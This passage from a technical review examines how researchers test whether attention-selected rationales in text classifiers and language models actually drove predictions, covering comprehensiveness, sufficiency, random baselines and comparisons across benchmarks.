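For attention, a flexible length made the rationales more comprehensive on the two datasets with long texts and less so on the two with short texts. The kept words alone preserved the prediction less well on all four, as expected of shorter rationales. The fall in comprehensiveness on SST is odd, because the procedure looks for the largest change after masking, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. If the search included the full 20%, the flexible length should have scored hardly any lower than the fixed one. An earlier version of the work, *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou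 and Aletras, 2021), also found mixed results. Masking the attention rationale reduced the classifier's F1 score on Evidence Inference to 36.8 with a flexible length and 46.0 with a fixed one, but on the other three datasets the flexible length reduced F1 slightly less.

In the extended version of *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), however, the vast majority of texts in MultiRC and Evidence Inference, which are long, did not need the maximum rationale length. On SST and AG News, the reduction was about one token.

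The same search can choose the scoring method for each text, and this helped more than choosing the length. With separate words and a fixed length, picking the best of six scoring methods for each text raised comprehensiveness on MultiRC to .59, from .42 for the best single method. Adding a flexible length raised it to .62. But the resulting rationale may not be based on attention. The search also requires extra predictions, which top-k attention does not. Testing one word at a time takes one run of the model for each word up to the maximum length. Testing in steps of 2% of the text was about seven times faster on the datasets with long texts and gave comparable results.

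The search also doesn't remove the need for arbitrary settings. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, adapted it to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that average about 4,300 tokens. They capped each rationale at 2.5% of the text, or roughly 108 tokens in an average case, and set a minimum of five tokens because a single token is unlikely to mean much to a lawyer. They allowed only continuous passages and extracted several per case, since a legal decision rarely rests on one. These choices are reasonable for long legal documents, but the researchers made them in advance, much as others choose 20%.

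### Testing several lengths

A researcher who doesn't know the best length can at least check whether the conclusions depend on it. Basu and Chakraborty did this for two decoders, GPT-2 and LFM2, on German and French texts. The table gives the win rate for attention, the percentage of random selections of the same size that the rationale beats. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

| Model and language | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
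|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-2, French | 48.1 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| LFM2, German | 42.2 | 52.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| LFM2, French | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |

For GPT-2 on German, attention does slightly worse than random words when the rationale keeps 10% of the text and clearly better at 50%. The random selections grow along with the rationale, so this improvement is not the trivial effect of length that raises agreement between methods. One possible explanation is that the words the model needs are mostly in the upper half of the ranking but not at the very top. However, a rationale that contains half the text is of little use as a summary. For GPT-2 on French, no length helps. The win rates for LFM2 rise and fall without a clear pattern, and the lowest one on French is at 20%.

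Basu and Chakraborty cite these results to justify 20% as a middle ground for all their experiments, including those in English. The results cover only two models and two languages, which is weak support, and the table doesn't show that 20% is a particularly good choice. Factors other than length can also change the result. In their main multilingual experiment, also at 20%, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 15.8% on French, compared with 49.0% in the table.

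## Testing whether the selected words drove the prediction

A researcher can test a rationale by running the classifier again on altered versions of the text and recording how far its output moves. Two measures from DeYoung and colleagues have become standard for this. Comprehensiveness compares the full text with a version that lacks the rationale, and sufficiency compares it with the rationale alone. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, and $p(\cdot)$ the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full text. Then

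$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Both scores use the probability of the class the model originally predicted, even if that prediction was wrong or the altered text makes another class more probable. High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words lowered this probability. Low sufficiency means that the selected words alone gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means a more sufficient rationale, and some researchers reverse the scale. Sun, for example, counts how often the predicted label stays the same when the model receives only the selected parts, so a higher count is better.

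### The running example

Attention selected "drags" and "superb" from "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving". Using new invented probabilities, suppose the classifier gives the full sentence a .90 probability of being positive. Removing the two words leaves "The plot but the acting is and moving", and the probability falls to .84.

| Words selected | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
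|---|---|---|---|---|
| drags, superb (attention) | .84 | .06 | .70 | .20 |
| superb, moving | .35 | .55 | .97 | -.07 |

The pair "superb, moving" scores far better on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the two words alone give a higher probability than the full sentence, which also contains a complaint about the plot.

The attention pair has low comprehensiveness even though the classifier used both words. Removing "superb" takes away evidence for the label and removing "drags" takes away evidence against it, so the two effects nearly cancel. Attention weights have no sign, so a rationale chosen by attention can include words that count against the label. Comprehensiveness rewards only words that support the predicted class, and every influential word that counts against that class lowers the score.

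The same problem complicates negative scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both measures to large language models, treats negative comprehensiveness as a sign that the explanation may be unfaithful. When attention selects the words, a negative score may also mean that the words mattered but favored another label. Removing them one at a time will usually show which is true.

Repeated evidence can also lower comprehensiveness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment that insults another editor twice. The human rationale missed the second insult. The marked words alone fully preserved the prediction of a personal attack, but removing them lowered its probability by only .001 because the second insult remained. A tester who measured only comprehensiveness would conclude that the marked words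 were irrelevant.

### Averaging over several lengths

DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several lengths, so that the result depends less on one choice of $k$. They remove, or keep, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the plain form that Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use, the average for comprehensiveness is

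$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{q \in \{1,5,10,20,50\}} \bigl(p(x) - p(x \setminus r_q)\bigr)$$

where $r_q$ contains the top $q$% of tokens. The average for sufficiency has $p(r_q)$ in place of $p(x \setminus r_q)$. DeYoung and colleagues' own formula has a sixth term and divides by six. If that term stands for the unaltered text, it adds nothing to comprehensiveness, and their figure is a sixth lower than the plain average for the same results. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which version each paper used.

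The average evaluates a ranking of words, not the particular rationale that a reader sees. In a long text, such as a 728-word film review, the lengths range from about 7 words at 1% to 364 at 50%. In a ten-word sentence, the three shortest lengths are all one word if the tester always removes at least one. The top word then determines three of the five terms, so the average is a weak measure of how well the method ranks the rest.

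### Why the scores need a baseline

The attention pair's comprehensiveness of .06 means little until we know what other pairs would score. Ten words form 45 pairs. If their average comprehensiveness is .08, a random pair would do slightly better on average than the pair chosen by attention. A score of .06 would be a good result if the average were .01.

Scores vary widely between classifiers and datasets. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, words ranked at random had an average sufficiency of .330 on film reviews but only .005 on a set of yes/no questions, where the classifier was poor and cutting the text hardly changed its output. A score near zero on those questions would therefore look excellent without showing that the selected words drove the prediction.

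A size-matched random baseline corrects for this by running the same test on random words, using as many words as the rationale contains. The numbers have to match because removing more text usually moves the output further. Sun compares methods that highlight single words with methods that highlight pairs of words or longer spans. Ten highlighted pairs can cover up to twenty tokens, so Sun alters the same number of distinct tokens for every method and for the random baseline.

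Longer texts have too many possible selections to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. DeYoung and colleagues average over 10 random orderings. That is enough for a dataset average but crude for a single text, where each random selection shifts the win rate by ten percentage points. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses five random orderings for each token that a model generates. Gradient and similar rankings can be tested in the same way as attention. The ranking in that paper did better than the random ones for 91% of the generated tokens when deleting words and for 78% when adding them back.

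The average and the win rate can lead to different conclusions, so both are worth reporting. In the running example, 17 of the 45 pairs contain "superb" or "moving", and a few of these, such as the pair made up of both words, have very high scores that raise the average. If most of the other 28 pairs score near zero, the attention pair can beat more than half of all pairs and still score below their average.

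Carton and colleagues add another reference point, the model's output for an empty text. They trained a classifier to detect personal attacks, and it predicted "no attack" by default. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", yet this empty rationale scored .971 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect. The score reflected the classifier's default prediction rather than any evidence in the comment.

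To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues divide by the difference between the outputs for the full text and for an empty one, $p(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus r)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{p(x) - p(r)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. If an empty text has a .50 probability of being positive, the attention pair's normalized scores are .06/.40 = .15 and 1 - .20/.40 = .50. If an empty text has a .85 probability, keeping no words lowers the prediction by only .05, while keeping "drags, superb" lowers it by .20, so the pair is worse than an empty rationale.

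Two rationales for the same text share a denominator, so normalizing cannot reverse their order. Normalizing matters when a researcher averages over texts or compares classes or models. On a fact-checking dataset, rationales for refuted claims had seemed much more comprehensive than those for supported claims, but normalizing removed most of that gap. Normalizing does not make the scores stable, however. Carton and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so a small difference between two methods may depend on when training stopped.

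### The objection that cut texts are unlike normal texts

The classifier in the example learned from complete sentences. Its output for a fragment like "The plot but the acting is and moving" may change because evidence is missing, or because the fragment is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this objection to removal tests, and it is the main objection to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

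Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find that version of the objection incomplete. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output. Asking what would have happened if the model had been familiar with that kind of fragment is asking about a different model with different training data.

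Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting values of the model's parameters and the settings its designers chose. Suppose a BERT model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a tester replaces the only word in an input with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word. The training data contained no input consisting of the mask token alone, so the model's output for it is largely an accident of training, yet every importance score in this test depends on that output. Two equally accurate models could therefore produce quite different scores.

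A size-matched random baseline partly answers this objection, since deleting random words also produces fragments. But a method that tends to select verbs might damage the grammar more than random deletion would, because deleting "is" breaks a sentence in a different way from deleting "superb".

### Replacing words and retraining the model

One response is to remove words in a way that leaves the text less unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed the same random tokens with each method and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that any difference between methods came from how unfamiliar the altered texts were. The two best methods were substituting the mask token and blocking all attention to the removed positions. Deleting tokens, as Carton and colleagues did, lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by up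 to 4.72 percentage points more than the best alternative, and replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10.45 points more.

Averaging the predictions over likely words filled into the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best way of removing words, although it seems more natural. A filled gap can contain new evidence. In "the acting is ___", a language model might propose "terrible", which would change the label, or "great", which would restore the evidence the tester wanted to remove. Zhao and Shan nevertheless compute importance scores by repeatedly replacing 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's guesses and recording the change in the output. No way of removing words is neutral, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical alterations, since masking and replacement can give different results.

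Another response is to train a new model on the cut texts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from incomplete inputs, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. ROAR takes a lot of computation, as the researchers trained five new models for every attribution method and every amount removed. It evaluates a method over a whole dataset and cannot test the rationale for one text. Redundancy also remains a problem, because accuracy may not fall until all the features that carry the same information are gone.

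The pattern of removals may also contain information about the class, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity*. If an attribution method always picked the last words of positive reviews and the first words of negative ones, the new model could predict the label from the position of the gap. *F-Fidelity* instead fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random gaps, which do not depend on any attribution method. The test then removes a random part of the rationale, but never more than the share of the input removed during fine-tuning.

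To check their procedure, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from a gradient method, which gave six versions whose correct order they knew. In one of their image experiments, the standard removal test ranked the versions in nearly the reverse order (a rank correlation of .81, where -1 would be perfect), while F-Fidelity did much better (-.60). On film-review sentences, the standard test ranked the versions almost perfectly, so the objection may be less serious for short texts than for images. But the experiment did not test whether the procedures can tell attention from a rival method, which is harder than telling a good explanation from pure noise.

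Hase and colleagues also train on texts with random gaps, but they use the resulting model for the task itself. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of .7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. They also searched for words with high comprehensiveness by trying many random selections and keeping the best. On yes/no questions, the best selections had an average comprehensiveness of .56 with the ordinary model and .32 with the new one. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to find when the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model, since some fragment will push the output to one extreme or the other.

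Their random search also shows how easily a search can produce a good score. With a budget of about 1,000 model runs per text, it found words with better sufficiency than LIME's in 9 of 10 comparisons. The best of many random selections is therefore much harder to beat than a random baseline, which uses their average. If a rationale was chosen by searching for high sufficiency, that sufficiency is also not independent evidence for the rationale.

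Training with gaps does not have to make a model worse. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets after fine-tuning RoBERTa with masked words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) go further with an 8-billion-parameter model that learns language by filling in masked tokens, so it can handle missing words from the start. With all these approaches, the results apply only to the model that had the special training. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier has to replace it or accept that the test describes a different model.

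### Removing words partially

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid removing whole words. They set a random part of each token's vector to zero, and the score decides how large that part is. If token $i$ has the vector $x_i$ and the score $a_i$, its altered vector is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

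Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element, and each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency test sets $q_i = a_i$, so it keeps more of the important tokens. The comprehensiveness test sets $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so it removes more of them. The word "superb" has a score of .24, so the sufficiency test keeps about 24% of its vector and the comprehensiveness test removes about 24%.

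These soft tests don't require choosing $k$, and they use the differences in score that the top-k rule discards. Vectors with random zeros are not normal inputs either, although dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, has a similar effect. A soft test also evaluates all the scores, while the reader of a top-k rationale sees only $k$ words, so attention could do well on the test and still put the wrong two words at the top.

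The scale of the scores also affects the results. The scores in the running example average .09, so the soft sufficiency test keeps only about 9% of the sentence. In a 500-word review they would average about .002, and the test would keep almost nothing unless the tester rescaled them. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this makes comparisons between methods unfair. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, so it can do better on both without being any better at finding the important words.

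Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the text. For each text and method, they raise all $m$ scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Keeping 20% of the running example requires an $\alpha$ of about .64. This raises the score of "superb" from .24 to .40 and that of "The" from .02 to .08, without changing how the words rank. The correction serves the same purpose in soft tests as matching the number of words does in ordinary ones. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ between 0 and 1 and report the area under the resulting curve.

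Huang and Chan introduced their own attribution method in the same paper. It did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, while no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The case for equal shares does not depend on that result, but the ranking of methods would be more convincing if it came from researchers with no method of their own in the comparison.

They also run each test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, and in the other it keeps the attention weights from the original text. Keeping the original weights isolates the effect of the missing content from the effect of attention shifting to other words. This is useful for top-k attention because the weights that produced the rationale may change when the text does.

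### Testing the measures themselves

Different measures can disagree. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of the same prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the best when they counted how many words they had to remove before the label changed, but the worst on sufficiency. Researchers have therefore also tried to find out which measures to trust.

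To choose between measures, they introduced diagnosticity. For two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction and a measure $F$, it is

$$D(F) = P(F \text{ scores } u \text{ better than } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues took $u$ from an established technique, such as LIME or a gradient method, and used random word scores for $v$. Of six measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the most diagnostic, and they needed fewer runs of the model than the others. This supports using them, but only if the established techniques are more faithful than random scores. It would be circular to assume the same about attention and then cite the result as evidence that attention is faithful.

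Zhao and Aletras made the same comparison and included attention among the techniques. Soft comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of .529, compared with .394 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency had .462, compared with .349. A coin toss would score .5, and only soft comprehensiveness exceeds that. Ties may explain some of the low values. The researchers set negative changes to zero, so two explanations can easily get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The results still give little reason to trust either the soft or the ordinary versions on a single text.

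Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for a firmer basis than random scores for judging faithfulness measures. They edited the facts stored in a language model so that they knew the reason for its answer. In one copy of the model, Berlin is the capital of France, and in another, London is. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. A good measure should therefore score that explanation higher for the first copy than for the second.

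None of the measures they tested was significantly above .50 on all four tasks and both models. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the model's written reasoning, was above .50 in all 8 cases, but significantly so in only 5. These measures are for explanations in prose, so the result is not direct evidence against comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The edits also did not always work. On a task about analogies, the edited model often gave the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one. Measures that record changes in probability did much better than versions that record only whether the answer changed. This finding probably carries over to word removal, which is a reason to prefer DeYoung and colleagues' definitions to counts of changed labels.

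### An order for testing a rationale

None of these tests is conclusive, but a careful tester can rule out the commonest mistakes by proceeding in this order:

1. Decide how to read the attention scores, how many words to keep and how to remove the others before looking at any results. Leave questions, instructions and special tokens in place.
2. Run the model on an empty text. If the predicted class has nearly the same probability as before, removal tests cannot say much about this prediction.
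3. Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for exactly the words that the reader will see. If comprehensiveness is low or negative, remove the words one at a time to find any that count against the label, and check the rest of the text for repeated evidence.
4. Test random selections with the same number of words, and report both their average and the share of them that the rationale beats.
5. Repeat the comparison with another way of removing words, such as the mask token instead of deletion. If the rationale beats random words under only one of the two, leave the question open or, where possible, switch to a model trained on texts with gaps and test that.
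6. Compare attention with other attribution methods only after these checks, with the same number of words and the same alterations for all of them. In a soft test, give all methods the same expected share of the text.

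## How top-k attention scores against random words, other methods and human highlights

For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues compared four ways to rank words: attention, a simple gradient method, LIME and random scores. On each dataset, they applied all four to the same trained classifier, so any difference in score comes from the ranking. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over several lengths, for the five datasets on which the classifier used BERT. The last column gives attention's lead over random words as a percentage of LIME's lead.

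| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Attention's lead as % of LIME's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | .034 | .037 | .059 | .212 | 2% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | .029 | .036 | .077 | .213 | 4% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | .072 | .080 | .124 | .223 | 5% |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | .081 | .105 | .180 | .437 | 7% |
| Movies (film reviews) | .058 | .129 | .142 | .187 | 55% |

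Removing the words with the highest attention lowered the predicted probability barely more than removing random words did, except on film reviews. LIME has an advantage in this test because its scores come from leaving out words. But the gradient method removes no words, and it still beat attention on all five datasets.

Attention did better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. On film reviews it scored .097, against .330 for random words. It was slightly better than random words on MultiRC and CoS-E, equal to them on FEVER, and clearly worse on e-SNLI (.583 against .487). It beat the gradient method on all of these datasets except e-SNLI. Compared with gradients, then, attention was better at finding words that preserve a prediction than at finding words whose removal changes it.

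DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well each ranking matched the words that annotators had marked. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the marked words are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores roughly the share of the text that annotators marked. Attention scored highest on Movies (.417, against .385 for gradients, .280 for LIME and .259 for random words), MultiRC and CoS-E, though on CoS-E it beat random by only .012. LIME scored highest on e-SNLI and FEVER, and on FEVER attention scored slightly below random. DeYoung and colleagues took these results as a sign that attention gives plausible explanations but not faithful ones.

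Attention's most impressive scores against human highlights probably don't reflect real agreement. On the two datasets with very long texts, where GloVe replaced BERT, attention scored .506 and .525 while no other method scored above .08. If every word has the same score, a common way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve draws a straight line between two points and returns just over .5, whichever words the annotators marked. Nearly uniform attention would also explain why, on one of these datasets, the clinical trials, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost identical to those of random words.

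LIME beat gradients in ERASER, but not in every comparison. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine versions of gradient and perturbation methods, but not attention, on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. They combined five measures, including agreement with human highlights and how far the classifier's performance fell as they masked words in steps of 10%. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while LIME came first in two.

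The version of the gradient method made a large difference, however. A gradient gives each word a vector, which the researchers reduced to one score by taking either its length or the average of its elements. For BERT on sentence pairs, gradients multiplied by the input had an overall score of .796 with the length and .364 with the average. Whether attention beats gradients therefore depends on which gradient method the researchers used. On film reviews, random scores did better overall than four of the nine methods.

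### Win rates in recent language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and a gradient method on seven decoders, with up to 500 texts from each of four English tasks. After selecting the top 20% of tokens, they proceeded as follows for each text:

1. Either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out listed words that would give away a label. The second option is called infilling.
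2. Measure how much of the prediction survives.
3. Do the same with 50 random selections of equal size to get the win rate.

Retention, the measure in step 2, is Carton and colleagues' normalized sufficiency without the limits of 0 and 1. It subtracts the probability for an empty prompt from the probabilities for the altered text and the full text, then divides the first result by the second. In the researchers' example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a .78 probability of being positive, and an empty prompt .50. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give .72, retention is .22/.28, or .79. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%. With infilling, the same two words might give only .61, and the win rate might fall to 68%.

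Even with 50 random selections, a win rate is weak evidence about a single text. Beating 46 of the 50 gives a p-value of 5/51, or about .10, under the researchers' significance test. The table shows attention's average win rates, with deletion first and infilling second.

| Model | SST-2 (review sentences) | IMDB (whole reviews) | e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
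| GPT-2, 1.5B | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2, 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
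| DeepSeek, 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%. Attention exceeds 60% under deletion in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and under both deletion and infilling in 11. It falls below 50%, which is worse than random words, in 4 combinations under deletion and 7 under infilling. Its win rate can differ widely between models on the same texts. On whole film reviews, it is about 95% in Qwen and about 40% in GPT-2.

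The removal method matters most for sentence pairs in Llama 3.2, where attention's win rate is 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infilling. The gradient method's win rate is about 83% in both tests, so attention scores slightly above it with deletion and far below it with infilling. Changing the removal method moves five of the 28 results across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. For most models, infilling gives higher win rates than deletion on whole reviews. The researchers suggest this is because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves the text too broken, whereas infilling keeps its length. A third removal method, replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words, reduced attention's win rate in GPT-2 on SST-2 from 59.8% to 12.9%. Basu and Chakraborty dismiss that result because the marker makes decoders produce degenerate output.

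With deletion, attention beat the gradient method in 25 of the 28 combinations, including all seven models on SST-2. The gradient method scored below 50% in half of the combinations. It often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and missed adjectives like "gorgeous". But it also produced the best deletion result, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on sentence pairs.

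The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across five prompts for SST-2, attention's win rate in GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. On sentence pairs, one prompt gave a win rate of 95.5% although the model chose the right label only 31% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels. A rationale can therefore pass the test even when the model is not doing the task. On whole reviews, GPT-2's standard prompt gave attention a win rate of 60.2% in the prompt experiment but 44.0% in the main experiment, so small differences between models in the table mean little.

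Across French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, attention did worse than random words in 12 of the 41 combinations with valid output under deletion, twice the share for English. In Llama 3.1, its win rate was 80.8% on French and 39.1% on German. Part of the difference between languages comes from the texts. When the researchers translated the same English sentences into both languages, attention's win rate in GPT-2 rose from 15.8% to 37.6% on French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% on German.

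In an appendix, Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT on five datasets. Attention's retention was .398 on SST-2, compared with .617 for LIME, and was the lowest of four methods on sentence pairs. On whole reviews, attention ranked second at .385, behind gradients at .519. It ranked first on MultiRC, but with a retention of only .103. Attention significantly beat 100 random selections on 33.2% of whole reviews and 0% of texts in the other four datasets.

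Those zeros don't necessarily mean that attention did no better than random selection. With 100 random selections, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the researchers' correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts in a dataset, no text can count as significant unless about 50 reach that minimum. In that case, attention could have beaten every random selection on 40 texts, eight times as many as expected by chance, and still have scored 0%.

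### Why the 2020 and 2026 results differ

On ERASER's comprehensiveness score, attention barely beat random words on four of five datasets and lost to gradients. In Basu and Chakraborty's test six years later, it usually beat both. The results differ partly because the two comparisons used different models and measured different things. Comprehensiveness removes the rationale, while Basu and Chakraborty's test keeps it and removes everything else. Their results should therefore be compared with ERASER's sufficiency scores, where attention beat gradients on most datasets. Compared this way, the two largely agree on film reviews. They still conflict on sentence pairs, where attention did worse than random in ERASER but had a win rate above 60% in all seven decoders under deletion.

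Huang and Chan's results also suggest that attention does better when a test keeps words than when it removes them. They compared last-layer attention with random scores in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on three classification and two text-generation datasets. Their soft tests give every method the same expected share of the text. Attention beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten comparisons, but on comprehensiveness in only seven. On SST-2, it scored lower than random on comprehensiveness in both models.

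Most methods in their comparison, including attention, had an advantage over random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. This seems to count against a 20% rationale, but the soft test is harsher on short rationales than a test of the exact words a reader sees. At an expected share of 20%, a soft test would keep "superb" in the running example only 40% of the time, while a top-k rationale always includes it.

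The 2020 and 2026 scores also came from different parts of the models. DeYoung and colleagues took them from one attention layer in a classifier trained for the task, while Basu and Chakraborty took them from all layers and heads of models that they only prompted. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the way of reading attention can matter within one model. It compares three ways of reading attention from the last position of the prompt with gradients, random scores and its own method, which traces the predicted word back through the network.

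They set the vectors of removed tokens to zero and tested many rationale lengths. The scores in the table are the average probability of the correct answer with only the top-ranked tokens, minus the average with those tokens removed, in percentage points. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Facts, Llama 3.1 | SQuAD, Llama 3.1 | IMDb, Llama 3.1 | IMDb, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | -1.2 |
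| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 | -27.8 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | -3.3 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| Researchers' own method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 | 26.3 |

For Llama 2 on film reviews, last-layer attention is hardly better than random, while mean attention is the best method in the table. In Llama 3.1, the two perform almost equally well. Rollout does worse than both in every column. A researcher who tested only one of these methods on Llama 2 could have concluded either that attention is hardly better than random or that it is the best method.

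Attention's scores also depend on the task. SQuAD consists of questions about passages, and Jantsch and colleagues used only those with answers of one or two words. The model has to find the answer in the passage, and a decoder uses attention to move information between positions, so the last position probably gives the answer a lot of weight. Mean attention did very well here even on removal, where taking out its top tokens left an average probability of 17%, compared with 51% for random tokens. In a film review the evidence is spread over many words, and attention's lead over random scores in Llama 3.1 shrinks to about 10 points.

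### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER's results suggested that attention agrees with people better than it reflects the model. Basu and Chakraborty later checked whether rationales that overlap more with human highlights also have higher win rates. On sentence pairs, the correlation for attention was .016 in GPT-2, .033 in DeepSeek and .016 in Mistral. With 350 to 460 texts per model, they could have missed only a correlation too weak to be useful. So the more sensible-looking of two attention rationales from the same model is not noticeably more likely to pass the test.

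Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested attention on Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, selecting as many words in each text as annotators had marked. They masked the selected words and counted how often the predicted label changed. For models without further training, the test was almost uninformative on two of the three datasets, because Mistral and Llama 2 gave nearly every text the same label. Masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of their predictions.

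The test worked better after the researchers trained the models on each task. The table shows the results for e-SNLI. F1 measures agreement with the human highlights, and the flip rate is the percentage of labels that changed.

| Words selected by | Mistral: F1 / flip rate | Llama 2: F1 / flip rate | Llama 3: F1 / flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 28 |
| Attention | 42 / 44 | 33 / 31 | 29 / 30 |
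| Gradient | 50 / 50 | 47 / 47 | 45 / 45 |
| Annotators | – / 50 | – / 50 | – / 51 |

In Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, attention beat random words in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on e-SNLI in Llama 3 the difference was 4 texts out of 300. The simple gradient method beat attention in all nine, on both flip rate and agreement with human highlights. This contradicts ERASER, where attention usually agreed with human highlights better than gradients did. Basu and Chakraborty also ranked attention above the gradient method, but they kept the selected words, while Fayyaz and colleagues removed them.

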